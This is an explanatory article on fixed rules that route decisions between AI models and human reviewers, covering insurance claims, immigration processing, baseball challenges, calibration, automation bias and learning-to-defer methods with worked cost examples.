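# Dividing decisions between people and machines by a fixed rule: when it helps and when it creates perverse incentives

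## What is a fixed rule for dividing decisions between people and machines?

Some insurers now settle many small claims without an employee reading them. The German insurer Allianz describes such a system in *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. A customer uploads an invoice, software extracts the text, and AI models check details such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy. If the system is uncertain, an employee decides the claim. In Allianz's German pet insurance business, software handled 49.7% of claims from start to finish in 2025, and customers with simple claims received their money within a few hours.

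A fixed allocation rule is set before cases arrive and determines whether a person or a model decides each one. Allianz uses such a rule for invoices, so nobody there chooses who will handle each one. Deferral is the step in which the model, or a rule applied to its output, passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Cases that go to a person are routed cases, and cases that the model decides with no person involved are automated cases. The reviewer is the person who decides the routed cases or checks the model's output.

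A fixed rule need not be permanent. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) explains in *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* that its staff update the rules behind its tools, but that the tools cannot create or adopt new rules on their own. By contrast, an employee who consults a chatbot only when she feels unsure follows no fixed rule, because she decides each time whether to use it.

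### Four common forms

The simplest rule lets the model decide when its confidence score is above a threshold and sends every other case to a person. The score is the probability the model gives that its answer is correct. If an insurer sets the threshold at 95%, the model pays a claim that it marks as valid with a score of 98%, and a clerk decides a claim with a score of 80%. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, 2023) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. Online content moderation now commonly works this way, with a model catching the obviously prohibited posts and people judging the ambiguous ones (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*). The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, how often the reviewer would be right, and how many cases the staff can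 handle. If clerks can read 300 claims a day and the threshold sends them 500, a queue builds up. Leitão criticized earlier research on deferring to people for mostly ignoring this limit.

An organisation can also divide cases by type, whatever the model's confidence. The US insurer Lemonade says in its *2025 Form 10-K* that its claims bot hands over any claim it has no authority to settle. A rule can also divide the steps within a single case. When a visitor to Canada applies to extend a stay, a tool may approve the person's eligibility, but an officer carries out the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. Sometimes the split depends on how fast a decision is needed. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) imagine a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but brakes by itself in an emergency, when no human could step in quickly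 enough.

Under a one-sided rule, the model may issue one outcome, but only a person may issue the other. Canada's immigration tools can approve eligibility, but IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, states that they can neither refuse an application nor recommend refusal. Allianz applies a similar rule in Australia to claims for spoiled food, which arrive in large numbers after natural catastrophes, and sends potential rejections to experienced claims handlers. For claims under 500 Australian dollars, processing time fell from around seven days to less than one. A US Medicare pilot also reserves refusals for people. The case for such rules is that a mistaken approval costs the insurer a small, known sum, while a mistaken refusal harms a customer who may never contest it. Some insurers don't follow such a rule. Lemonade's bot both pays and declines claims, often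 within seconds.

The remaining common form gives one party the final decision. Where that party is a person, Baum and Laux distinguish a gate from a switch. A clerk acts as a gate if no payment goes out until she signs it, and holds a switch if every payment goes out at five o'clock unless she stops it. The two look alike on an organisation chart, but if the clerk does nothing, the gate stops every payment and the switch stops none. Company descriptions can leave such details unclear. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, a human makes the final payout decision in what appears to be the same food-spoilage system. The company's other account mentions only the escalation of potential rejections, so it is unclear whether anyone still signs off the approvals.

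A fixed rule can also give a machine the final decision. Since the 2026 season, Major League Baseball players have been able to challenge an umpire's call of a ball or a strike, and a tracking system then settles the matter. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge. Each team starts with two challenges and loses the right after two failures, according to the league's statistics site, Baseball Savant. The system overturned 54% of challenged calls in its first season (Blum, 2026, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*). Because players challenge the calls they think are wrong, this figure reflects how well they use the rule, not umpires' general accuracy. Catchers succeeded far more often than batters, and by one calculation the Cincinnati Reds gained a net 16.8 runs from challenges while Cleveland lost 13.4.

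### Routing and advice

In routing, either a person or a machine decides each case, whereas in advice a person decides after seeing the model's recommendation. Nalisnick and colleagues treat these as separate workflows, alongside a less common one in which a formula combines the two judgements, and they call advice by far the most popular. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that the weakness of advice is that the person must tell good recommendations from bad ones after seeing them. It proposes that the person and the AI system first judge each case independently.

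The distinction affects what an organisation can learn from its mistakes. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim under pure routing, the file shows whether the model or the clerk made the error. If the model advised the clerk instead, she may have used her own judgement or followed the model's, and there is no way to tell which from the file alone.

Real systems often mix the two. At the end of 2025, Lemonade automated roughly 55% of its claims. Its bot assigns the claims it doesn't settle to staff based on their specialty, workload and schedule. The software also gives the employee instructions for the next steps and, where possible, a finding on coverage and alerts about suspicious activity.

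A person who is handed a case can infer something from the handover itself, even if the machine passes on nothing else. A Canadian officer who receives an application knows that the tool did not approve it, and might count that against the applicant. IRCC trains its officers not to do this, and most of the visitor applications that its tool leaves undecided are later approved. The department also has a tool that looks for patterns of misuse, but does not show its output directly to the officers who decide individual applications.

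Designers can choose how much the reviewer sees. *Selective prediction* shows the model's output on some cases and hides it on others, and *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tests this method on clinicians. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let a system learn both who should handle a case and what information that expert should receive, with a penalty attached to each choice.

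### Fitts's lists and their critics

The idea of giving each task to whichever party does it better is much older than modern AI. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. Fitts and his colleagues thought people were better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, storing information briefly and reasoning deductively. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* points out that sensors and computers have since overtaken people in several of the abilities on the human list, and that attempts to agree on a replacement list have failed.

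A more serious criticism would apply even if the lists were up to date. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied process plants and flight decks, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Designers automated what they could and left the operator with the rest, which she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Those tasks were the hard ones, and operators' skills faded because they had less practice. Operators also wouldn't keep a close watch on equipment that had worked acceptably for a long time. Bainbridge therefore concluded that giving people and machines the tasks each did best was "no longer sufficient".

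Fitts's report had already warned of some of this, though its lists were remembered longer than its warnings. It cautioned against assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down, citing pilots who lose skill by relying on the autopilot.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, wanted to stop dividing work by what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", the phrases that MABA-MABA abbreviates. They argued that automation transforms the work people do, so the useful question is how people and machines can get along together. This goes too far for an insurer, which still has to decide which claims its software may pay. But the objection exposes an assumption in any such decision, that people will be as accurate after the division as they were before it. A clerk might once have read a hundred claims a day, eighty of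 them easy. Once the software takes the easy ones, she no longer sees the ordinary claims that taught her what a normal claim looks like, so her accuracy on the doubtful ones may change.

### Calibration, automation bias and moral hazard

A confidence threshold works as intended only if the model's scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the model is right. Of 1,000 claims that it decides with 95% confidence, it should get about 950 right. If it gets only 850 right, the insurer has accepted 150 errors where it expected about 50.

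Whether a model is calibrated depends on which group of cases is checked, as the formal definition in Nalisnick and colleagues makes explicit. A model might give a score of 95% to equal numbers of dog and cat claims, and be right on 99% of the dog claims and 91% of the cat claims. Its scores are then calibrated over all the claims, but cat owners face nine times the error rate of dog owners. Calibrated scores can also be useless. If 90% of all claims are valid, a model that marks every claim as valid with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

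The reviewer can also fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a clerk who sees an alert for suspicious activity might refuse the claim without opening the receipts. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, suspects something similar in Canada. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, she argues that officers look for reasons to refuse a file once it carries a high-risk flag, and she cites internal figures suggesting that they spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. Her evidence about how officers treat flagged files is thin, because she has seen risk-indicator language in their notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases. This could mean either that flags are rarely used or that they are poorly recorded.

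Moral hazard is the temptation to make less effort when effort is burdensome and nobody can observe it. Suppose a clerk must confirm each payment that a model proposes. A proper check takes ten minutes and almost never finds a problem, and her manager sees only that she clicked "confirm". If she clicks without checking, she saves ten minutes, and the rare bad payment will probably look like an honest mistake.

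This clerk behaves like the clerk with automation bias, but for a different reason. The biased clerk trusts the machine too much, while this one may know quite well that it makes mistakes. Better training or a clearer display might help the biased clerk. This one needs a reason to do the work, and making her record each check may not give her one. Bainbridge noted that plant operators can write down numbers in a log without noticing what they are.

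### Why organisations choose fixed rules

The obvious attractions are lower cost and greater speed. Lemonade reports that efficiency gains cut its cost per pet claim from $65 to $14. But the company does not separate the effect of automation from that of growth, and its pet insurance premiums grew more than 35-fold, which would probably have lowered the cost per claim anyway. Allianz's fall from seven days to less than one is also a before-and-after figure reported by the company. IRCC gives a different reason, which is that officers have more time for complex files when tools handle the routine ones.

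Fixed rules should also make decisions more consistent, since two claims with the same details take the same path whoever is on duty. A written rule can also be audited. In Canada, lawyers examine each rule against the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, migration officers compare it with programme requirements, and data analysts check that it groups applications sensibly. IRCC then regularly compares the tools' results with those of full human reviews. Applicants cannot check the rules themselves, because IRCC keeps them secret to prevent fraud. Fixed rules in general are open to this kind of manipulation, since anyone who knows where the line is can try to fall on the side that suits them.

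The reviewer, the model's maker and the organisation using the model have the most to gain or lose from where the line between human and machine decisions is drawn. The reviewer puts in the effort of judging cases. The maker chooses what to train the model for, and the model's scores determine which cases are automated. The organisation sets the rule, saves wages on every automated case and may bear only part of the loss from a wrong decision. EU law calls the maker the provider and the organisation the deployer, but one firm can be both. Lemonade builds its own claims software and pays the claims, so a refusal can save it both staff time and the payout. The company says it works to minimise incentives to deny legitimate claims, partly by passing some of its losses to reinsurers and partly by aiming to give leftover money to charities its customers choose, although its board may decide not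 to donate.

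## How is the best dividing line calculated?

To set a threshold, an organisation needs at least two figures, the cost of a wrong decision and the cost of deferring a case to a person. Chow's reject rule of 1970 calculates the threshold from these costs. In the general form given in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), the model should defer whenever the expected cost of its own error is at least as high as the cost of deferring. Suppose a wrongly decided claim costs an insurer $100 and deferring costs $10. A claim with a 15% chance of error has an expected cost of $15, so it goes to a clerk. A claim with a 5% chance of error has an expected cost of $5, so the model decides it. The two costs are equal at a 10% chance of error, so the threshold is a confidence score of 90%.

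When there are only two possible answers, the rule defers the doubtful cases in the middle. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses the rule using c, the cost of deferring as a share of the cost of an error. The insurer's c is 0.1, so the model pays a claim if the probability that it is valid is above 90%, refuses it if the probability is below 10%, and defers in between. The rule treats a claim at 92% the same as one at 99%. But it is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has exact probabilities in practice.

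### When the person is weak too

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every deferral, as if the person were equally good at every case. In a medical example from *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), a model for detecting melanoma is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient would have been better off with the model's uncertain answer. The rule can also leave a case with a fairly confident model when the doctor would almost never get it wrong.

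The remedy is to compare the model with the person on each case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule that makes the fewest errors when all errors count the same and human review carries no penalty. The rule hands a case to the person when the person's probability of being right about it exceeds the model's confidence score, which is the probability the model assigns to its most likely class. Under this rule, a model with 60% confidence keeps a case if the person would be right only 55% of the time, while a model with 95% confidence hands one over if the person would be right 99% of the time.

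### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims. On the 600 easy claims, the model gets 98% right and the clerk gets 95%. On the 300 medium-difficulty claims, the model gets 85% right and the clerk gets 90%. On the 100 hard claims, the model gets 60% right and the clerk gets 85%. Each error still costs $100, and each review costs $10.

| Who decides | Correct | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
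|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides every claim | 90.3% | $9,700 | $0 | $9,700 |
| Clerk decides every claim | 92.5% | $7,500 | $10,000 | $17,500 |
| Clerk decides the hard claims | 92.8% | $7,200 | $1,000 | $8,200 |
| Clerk decides the hard and middling claims | 94.3% | $5,700 | $4,000 | $9,700 |

The most accurate rule gives the clerk both the hard and the middling claims, but it costs $1,500 more than the cheapest rule and the same as having no clerk at all. Reviewing the hard claims costs $1,000 and prevents 25 errors, which saves $2,500. Reviewing the middling claims costs $3,000 and prevents 15 errors, which saves only $1,500. A review saves money only if the gain in accuracy, multiplied by the cost of an error, is greater than the cost of the review. At these prices, the clerk must be more than 10 percentage points more accurate than the model. If an error cost more than $200, the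 middling claims would also be worth reviewing.

Chow's rule with a deferral cost of $10 would have picked the more expensive option for middling claims. The model's expected cost is $15 on a middling claim and $40 on a hard one, so the rule would send both to the clerk. But on a middling claim, the clerk's own errors add an expected $10 to the $10 review, for a total of $20.

The insurer also needs to know how much it can overestimate the clerk's accuracy before the rule stops saving money. Sending her only the hard claims breaks even if she gets 70% of them right. Her errors would then cost $3,000 and her reviews $1,000, and the $4,000 total equals the cost of the model's errors on the same claims.

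### When one kind of error costs more

So far a wrong payment and a wrong refusal have cost the same. If their costs differ, the insurer has to compare expected costs, and the best dividing line depends on whether the model would pay or refuse the claim. For example, a clerk might wrongly pay 10% of invalid claims and wrongly refuse 5% of valid ones, again at $10 per review.

Suppose a claim is 80% likely to be valid, so the model would pay it. If both kinds of error cost $100, the model's decision has an expected cost of $20 and the clerk's has an expected cost of $16, including the review, so the claim should go to her. If a wrong refusal costs $400 instead, her expected cost rises to $28 because she might refuse a valid claim. The model's stays at $20, so the model should pay the claim without sending it to her.

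The change has the opposite effect on a claim that is 10% likely to be valid, which the model would refuse. When both errors cost $100, the model's refusal has an expected cost of $10 and the clerk's decision one of $19.50, so the model should decide. When a wrong refusal costs $400, the model's expected cost rises to $40 and the clerk's to $21, so the clerk should decide. Higher costs for wrong refusals therefore bring the best rule closer to a one-sided rule like the one Allianz uses for spoiled food.

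### Learning the rule from past decisions

Real claims don't arrive labelled as easy, middling or hard, but an insurer may have a file of past claims, with the correct answer for each and the decision a clerk made at the time. Learning to defer is a family of methods that use such records to train a router, which assigns each case to a person or the model. Often they train the model as well.

Madras and colleagues introduced the name. Their method minimises the whole system's loss, counting the model's loss on the cases it keeps and the person's loss on the cases it passes on. They proved that if the person's expected loss is the same on every case, this method is equivalent to the older approach, which sets a fixed penalty for deferring.

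They tested the method on records of criminal defendants and of patients, with a second neural network that had extra information standing in for the human decision-maker. In one test they made this simulated person unreliable by flipping 30% of its decisions about younger defendants or about male patients. This left it less accurate overall than the model, yet the best combination of the two beat either one alone, because the router had learned to defer more often in the group where the simulated person was reliable. A threshold on the model's score could not have done this, because predicting where the person is unreliable requires information about the case itself.

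Training a system to make fewer errors is harder than it sounds. A tiny change to a neural network's settings usually changes no decision at all, so a count of errors gives no hint of which way to adjust them. Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that should be lowest where the errors are fewest. In Mozannar and Sontag's version, the network produces one score for each possible answer and one more for deferring. A standard formula, the softmax, converts these scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The loss on a past case is then:

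loss = −log(share of the correct answer) − R × log(share of deferring)

R is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 if not. The first term is large when the network gives the correct answer a small share, so reducing it trains the network to classify. The second term is large when the network gives deferring a small share on a case the person got right. If the person got the case wrong, the second term is 0, and any share given to deferring just leaves less for the correct answer. If the person got it right, the correct answer and deferring both need a large share to keep the two terms small, but the shares must add up to 1.

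Minimizing this loss produces the optimal rule. The average loss is lowest when each option's share equals its chance of being right divided by 1 plus the clerk's chance of being right. Suppose a hard claim is 60% likely to be valid and the clerk would be right 85% of the time. "Valid" gets 0.60/1.85, or 0.32, "invalid" gets 0.40/1.85, or 0.22, and deferring gets 0.85/1.85, or 0.46. Deferring has the largest share, so the claim goes to the clerk. For an easy claim that is 98% likely to be valid, with a clerk who is right 95% of the time, "valid" gets 0.50 and deferring gets 0.49, so the model decides. The divisor is the same for every option, so the option with the largest share is always the one most likely to be right. A surrogate loss is called consistent if minimizing it produces the optimal rule.

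Mozannar and Sontag also add an adjustable weight to the first term for cases the person got right. Lowering this weight shifts the network's training toward cases the person got wrong. They also let the cost of review vary between cases, because some claims take longer to read.

### Why the best rule can be hard to find

Consistency is a guarantee about a network that could represent any function. Real models are more limited. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied the simplest limited case in *Who Should Predict?*, using a linear model and a linear router, each of which separates the data with a single straight boundary. The earlier methods failed to find a good pair even on a dataset built so that some such pair would make no errors.

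They then proved that even when a perfect pair exists, no fast algorithm can reliably find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless two classes of computational problems, NP and RP, are the same. Complexity theorists generally doubt that they are. Without deferral, finding a perfect linear model is easy when one exists. Deferral makes the problem hard because the algorithm must choose two boundaries at once, and the best place for each depends on the other.

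The result concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out good solutions to particular problems. In their exact method, Mozannar and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The program needs two yes-or-no variables and four constraints for each past case, so 1,000 claims would require 2,000 such variables and 4,000 constraints. Commercial software can solve moderately large programs of this type, but not very large ones.

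For bigger datasets they proposed a new surrogate loss. If a perfect pair exists within the chosen type of model, the pair that minimises this loss is also perfect. The hardness result implies that no fast procedure can always reach that minimum, but the loss performed well in their tests.

### Training the model and the router together or separately

The simplest approach is to train the model as if it would decide every case, then keep it fixed and train only the router. Joint training adjusts both at once, so the model doesn't need to fit the cases it will never decide. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the advantage with two groups of cases. The person is perfect on the larger group, whose pattern is too complicated for a linear model. If the linear model is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and may fail to separate the classes in either. If it is trained with a router, the larger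 group can go to the person and the model can learn the smaller one properly.

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, calculated how much separate training can increase the error rate. The worst-case increase depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern a type of model can fit. If the model's VC dimension is d, the increase is at least 1/(d + 1) and at most the router's VC dimension divided by d. A linear model with nine inputs has a VC dimension of 10, so for some combination of data and reviewer, separate training would cause at least nine extra errors per 100 cases. The worst-case increase is much smaller for a model that can fit far more complicated patterns than its router can.

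Separate training also makes better use of the data when few human decisions are recorded. An insurer may know the right outcome of 100,000 claims but have a clerk's independent decision on only 2,000 of them. It can train the model on all 100,000 and the router on the 2,000, whereas plain joint training can use only the 2,000. Charusaie and colleagues found that separate training can have the better guarantee in this situation, provided the type of model is rich enough to include the best possible classifier.

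In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) object to joint training because it makes the model worst at the cases that normally go to people. If half the staff are ill one day and the model has to decide those cases, it will do badly. For an organisation with a powerful model and few recorded human decisions, separate training looks safer.

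### What the router cannot see

People often know things that never reach the computer. A claims clerk might telephone a vet, and a doctor may have treated the patient for years. This is one of the main reasons to defer to them, but it also makes it harder to route cases well. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that a router without this information generally can't match the ideal rule.

Suppose a group of claims looks identical to the software, and the model gets 85% of them right. In half of them the vet answers the phone, and the clerk is right 95% of the time. In the other half nobody answers, and she is right 70% of the time. The router has only her average of 82.5% for the whole group, so it leaves every claim to the model. If it could tell the two halves apart, it would send the first half to her, and overall accuracy would rise from 85% to 90%.

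Even without hidden information, the router's estimates must be accurate enough to tell which cases the person handles better and which the model does. This gets harder as the person's expertise becomes more specialised. Nalisnick and colleagues note that a router that captured all of the person's expertise might make their involvement unnecessary.

### Limited staff and several reviewers

An ideal rule may send a clerk more claims than she can read. The exact method of Mozannar and colleagues can cap the share of cases that go to people. Suppose the clerk in the 1,000-case example can read only 200 claims, and the insurer wants as few errors as possible. Her review raises the chance of a correct decision by 25 percentage points on a hard claim and by 5 on a middling one. She should therefore read all 100 hard claims and 100 of the middling ones, which brings accuracy to 93.3%.

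The clerk should start with the claims where her review improves accuracy the most, which aren't always the ones the model is least sure about. If she got only 62% of the hard claims right, reviewing one would improve accuracy by just 2 percentage points, so she should start with the middling claims, even though the model is more confident about those.

A cap can make the calculation difficult. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, proved that finding the best rule is NP-hard if the rule must treat all cases that look the same in the same way. The problem resembles packing a bag with items of different sizes and values, where a valuable item may not fit in the space left. It becomes much easier if the rule can choose at random, for example by sending the clerk a random third of the middling claims, but two identical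 claims may then be handled differently.

With several reviewers, sending each case to the most accurate person can overload one employee and waste her skill. Suppose a senior clerk gets 95% of dog claims and 90% of cat claims right, while a junior clerk gets 90% and 70%. There are 100 claims of each kind, and each clerk can read 100. The senior clerk is better at both, but she should read the cat claims, because the two clerks then get 180 claims right, compared with 165 if she reads the dog claims.

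Alves and colleagues built a system for this problem and tested it on bank-account fraud. One model estimates whether an application is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. An optimisation program then assigns a whole batch of applications without exceeding any analyst's daily limit. The system needs only one analyst's decision per case for training, whereas many earlier methods required every reviewer's decision on every case.

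Across six scenarios with nine simulated analysts, the system reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. In the central scenarios, missing a fraud cost about 17 times as much as rejecting an honest applicant. The tests gave the model and each analyst about a tenth of the cases, so they measured how well the system assigned cases but not how well it chose how many to automate.

Even a simpler system benefits from knowing what each expert is good at. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used labels from real people to build three simulated experts, each knowledgeable about four of ten kinds of image. Under the comparison rule, the model classified an image itself if it was at least 50% confident and otherwise sent it to a random expert. When the learned router consulted an expert, the expert was substantially more likely to be right than under the comparison rule.

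Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the mathematical guarantees to several experts. For one form of joint training, they showed that the system's excess errors are at most its excess surrogate loss times a multiplier, which is the number of possible answers plus the number of experts. With two answers and three experts, the multiplier is five. This bound leaves out terms that disappear if the choice of functions is unlimited. So training that brings the surrogate loss close to its minimum also brings the errors close to their minimum.

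With more than two experts, counting the model, their guarantees for training only the router need the stronger assumption that at most one expert is right on any given case. An insurer with one model and one clerk doesn't need this assumption. An insurer with one model and two competent clerks does, but would break it on almost every easy claim because more than one of them would be right.

Their experiments also show the danger of ignoring the cost of reviews. On a set of house-number photographs, the new method got 96.08% right, compared with 95.78% for an earlier one. But it let the model decide only 27% of the cases, while the earlier method let it decide 79%. At the insurer's prices, the extra reviews would cost about $5,180 per 1,000 cases and prevent three errors worth $300. This is not a flaw in the mathematics, because the calculation did not include a review cost, but an organisation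 that copied the method without adding one would waste a lot of money.

### Gaps between groups

A rule that raises average accuracy can also widen the accuracy gap between groups of people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let models decline their least confident cases and measured accuracy on the rest, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models declined more cases, but the groups with the lowest accuracy often gained little or nothing.

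On a language task where the model judged how two sentences were related, accuracy for the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when the model declined half of all cases. For the second-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. On a task of identifying celebrities' hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell. The more confident the model was about people in that group, the more likely it was to be wrong.

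This happened because the models had learned shortcuts. Patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, including those not yet diagnosed or treated. If the model clears them with high confidence, a confidence threshold never sends them to a doctor.

The 98% accuracy in the insurer's easy band could hide a gap like the one between dog and cat owners in the calibration example. Routing the hard claims to a clerk doesn't help customers whose claims the model gets wrong with high confidence.

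Jones and colleagues measured only the cases the models kept, so we can't tell from their results how fair the final decisions would be once people had decided the rest. Charusaie and Samadi showed that a fair model and a fair person can still produce an unfair system. For example, both might be 90% accurate in each of two groups, but make different mistakes in the first group and the same mistakes in the second. Good routing can then lift accuracy well above 90% in the first group but can't improve it in the second.

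Wider gaps between groups can be avoided. In the simulations by Madras and colleagues, the most accurate deferring systems were also the most accurate for their worst-off subgroup. Jones and colleagues found that letting a model decline cases helped every group if the model was first trained to perform similarly across groups, although this requires knowing each person's group during training. Designers can also require equal error rates across groups when they calculate the rule, as Mozannar and colleagues do. An organisation that checks only the overall accuracy of its automated cases will not notice if the gaps widen.

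### The assumption about the person

All these methods take the person's accuracy from past decisions and assume it will hold once the rule is in force. Madras and colleagues treat the decision-maker as fixed, as do Mozannar and colleagues. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in expert behaviour among the things its analysis leaves out.

People's accuracy can change even within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a router that uses the time and the person's recent results. In tests on the recorded answers of three people labelling images, it improved accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over a router that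 ignored time, although the smallest gain could have been chance.

This only partly relaxes the assumption. The router still learns most of the pattern from past sessions, and in these experiments the person's accuracy depended on the time but not on which cases the router sent. The router also receives the person's results only on deferred cases, so a system that rarely defers may not detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues mention another method that lets accuracy depend on how much work the person has already done, which is closer to the effect of a rule.

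As Dekker and Woods pointed out, automation also changes the work. The clerk's 85% accuracy on hard claims comes from when she read all 1,000 claims. Under the cheapest rule she reads only the hard 100, and if her accuracy on them fell below 70%, the insurer would lose less money by letting the model decide every claim.

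## Does routing beat the model alone, the person alone, or letting people choose?

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how well people judged factual statements with a model's help, calculated the best routing rule from the results, and tested it on new people. Routing was more accurate than the model alone, people alone or people with advice, but it beat the model alone by only 1.6 percentage points.

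### The fact-checking experiment

The statements came from a database built from Wikipedia, and 65.4% of them were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in mid-2024, had no internet access and estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers then calibrated these probabilities.

The calculation uses a single curve, V(x), where x is the model's probability that a statement is true and V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. Deciding alone, the model answers "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when it is below, so its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The model should decide a case when that chance is higher than V(x), and a person should decide it otherwise. For example, when x was 81%, the model was right 81% of the time and people were right about 79% of the time, so involving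 them lowered accuracy. When x was 57%, people were right about 64% of the time and the model 57%.

A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the model, because she could always copy its answer. If V(x) falls below the model's accuracy, people must be giving the model's probability too little weight compared with their own evidence.

The method assumes that how well a person does (V) depends only on the percentage they see (x). A person who sees 70% must do equally well whether the model gave that statement 70% or the figure is the average for a group in which half the statements scored 50% and half scored 90%. If this holds, researchers can measure the curve once and use it to predict the accuracy of untested rules.

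In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements and always saw the model's probability. They could search the web and learned the right answer after each statement. Each correct classification earned them 35 cents, and more accurate answers also improved their chances in a $20 lottery. They got 73.5% of the statements right, almost the same as the 73.3% the model would have got alone.

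People and the model had similar averages but did well on different statements. When x was 50%, the model could do no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than the model. The best rule therefore sent people the statements between those two figures and let the model decide the rest, which roughly means sending people the statements where the model's confidence score was below two-thirds.

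### Five policies compared

The second stage tested this rule and four alternatives on 2,000 new participants. Each judged 40 statements, eight under each policy, in random order. Under the routing policies, people judged only the statements routed to them, and the researchers calculated the model's accuracy on the others from its calibrated probabilities.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
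|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, with the model's probability shown | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |
| Routing, with the probability hidden | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
| Person decides everything and sees the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| Person decides everything and sees one of three signals | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds |
| Person decides everything without the model | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |

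The times are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero. The three signals showed people only whether a statement's probability was in the low, middle or high range. They were about as useful as the exact probability.

When people had to decide every statement, advice raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. But they still did worse than the model alone, and they spent more than twice as long per statement as under routing. When the rule sent people only the doubtful statements, showing them the model's probability added just 0.2 points, which could have been chance. V(x) is fairly flat in the middle, so knowing whether a doubtful statement scored 45% or 60% makes little difference.

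All five results came within 1.6 points of the predictions. The largest miss was for people working without the model, who did better than predicted. This is probably because statements the model was confident about were also slightly easier for people, so people's accuracy did not depend only on x.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested a formula that combined each person's answer with the model's probability. It reached 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for routing, so asking people to judge every statement would have taken far more of their time for almost no gain.

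These comparisons leave out the cost of reviews. The rule sent people about 45% of the statements, or roughly 28 reviews for every error it prevented compared with the model alone. At the insurer's prices of $10 per review and $100 per error, it would spend about $280 to prevent each $100 error. Sending people the statements closest to 50%, where their advantage was 12 points, would still save money, but sending them those at 57%, where it was only 7, would not.

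### What people knew about the rule

Methods that treat a person's accuracy as fixed can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a one-sided rule that they did not test. The model marks a statement as true if its probability is above 58%, and people decide the rest without seeing a score.

People's accuracy on the same statements with no rule in force suggests they would get 61.2% of the routed ones right, while V(x) predicts 65.3%. The second figure is higher because people who know the rule also know that the statements they receive are less likely than average to be true, and can use this when they judge. Being handed a case is informative, as it is for Canada's immigration officers, but it helps only people who have a roughly correct idea of what the model approves.

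### Why people did worse than the model on confident cases

People might ignore a confident model because they distrust it or because they trust themselves too much. Agarwal and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing people's answers with and without the model's probability. Without it, people's answers depend only on their own evidence, so the researchers could measure how reliable that evidence was. They then estimated how people combined their evidence with the model's probability and compared this with Bayes' rule, the formula for combining evidence correctly.

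People's overconfidence was the main problem. Correcting the weight they gave their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the model would have raised it by only 0.1 points. First-stage participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as definitely false.

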